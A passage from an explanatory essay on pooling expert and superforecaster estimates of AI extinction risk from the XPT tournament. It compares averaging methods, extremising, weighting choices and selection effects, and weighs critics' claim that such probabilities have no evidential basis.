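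Tournament results do not settle which method is better for small risks. Atanasov and colleagues found error scores of 0.156 for a weighted mean of probabilities and 0.157 for one based on odds, after making other adjustments to both. But most tournament questions are not about events with a probability near 1%, where the two methods can give very different results. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to low forecasts, and if one person forecasts exactly zero, the combined estimate is zero regardless of the other forecasts.

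Extremising would make a much larger difference. With a = 2, the value that Dana and colleagues used, 1.69% becomes 0.03%. With a = 1.32, which Atanasov and colleagues used for teams of superforecasters, it becomes 0.47%. Researchers chose these values because they worked for geopolitical questions, and there is no evidence that they suit questions about extinction. The case for extremising is also weak here because it assumes that forecasters each hold different evidence, and XPT participants had months to share theirs.

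### Choosing how much weight each group gets

The table shows how the combined estimate depends on the experts' share of the weight, with a possible reason for each choice.

| Weight on experts | Possible reason | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | The experts joined because they were worried | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 25% | Every person should count equally, and 29 of the 117 were AI experts | 1.04% | 0.64% |
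| 50% | The groups were equally accurate on the resolved questions | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 75% | The experts did better on AI benchmarks, counted as one result | 2.35% | 1.80% |
| 100% | The superforecasters knew too little about AI | 3% | 3% |

Counting every person equally makes the result depend on how many people the organisers recruited from each group. If they had recruited 88 AI experts with the same median, the experts' weight would have risen from 25% to 50%, and the arithmetic mean from 1.04% to 1.69%, without any new evidence about AI.

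Most of the other reasons are judgements about selection. Someone who thinks the experts entered the field, or the tournament, because they were already worried would give them a low weight, while someone who thinks they became worried by studying the evidence would give them a high one. Someone might also give the experts a high weight because they suspect that talented forecasters leave for AI safety work once they become worried, which would make the remaining superforecasters' median too low.

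Correcting for selection before combining the groups is clearer than adjusting their weights. If the more worried AI experts were 2.2 times as likely as the others to join the XPT, the median for the whole field would be about 0.5% instead of 3%. Averaging this with the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 0.44%. Leaving the experts' figure at 3% and cutting their weight from 50% to about 2% would give the same result, but it would suggest that AI experts have almost nothing to contribute, when the actual problem would be that the more worried ones were overrepresented.

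### Whether the numbers have any basis

Some critics think no choice of weights can help. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that when people forecast extinction from AI, they "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes them and extends the argument to surveys. Rain forecasts use physics and long records, and estimates of plane crash risk use a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. Shendruk says combining experts' predictions is just "turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

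Statistics supports part of this argument. Averaging removes the errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors that people share. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of c, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

(c + (1 − c) / n) × the error variance of one forecast

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging 29 people's estimates reduces the typical error by about 28%, and averaging a million would reduce it by only 29%. If everyone's estimate is mostly guesswork from the same few arguments, the average will also be mostly guesswork.

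But forecasters can have evidence about events with no past cases. The Good Judgment Project's questions included one-off events, such as whether an American prisoner would leave North Korea by a certain date, and some people consistently forecast such events better than others. Forecasters of AI risk can similarly use evidence about how quickly AI is improving, how well safety methods work and how governments respond to danger. However, the project could check its forecasts within months and see whose reasoning worked, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of extinction.

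Experts did better than the public on the XPT's resolved questions, although Shendruk also claims that their guesses are no better than anyone else's. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Her claim is more defensible for extinction, because accuracy on the short-run questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of extinction risk.

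Someone can reject these probabilities and still accept other forecasts about AI. Narayanan himself co-authored LEAP's first report, which mostly covers measurable outcomes such as electricity use and benchmark scores. Those forecasts will prove right or wrong within a few years, and the panel can learn from the results.

Another reply is that governments have to act on some view of the risk, even if nobody writes down a number. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if AI extinction risk this century is above 0.1%. Then 0.38%, 1.07%, 1.69% and 3% all support it, and the choice of weights doesn't matter. If the measure is worth its cost only above 1%, the superforecasters' 0.38% counts against it, while the other three figures support it. An official who used the 1.07% to justify the measure would be relying on a margin of 0.07 percentage points, far smaller than the effect of choosing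 a different weight or kind of mean.
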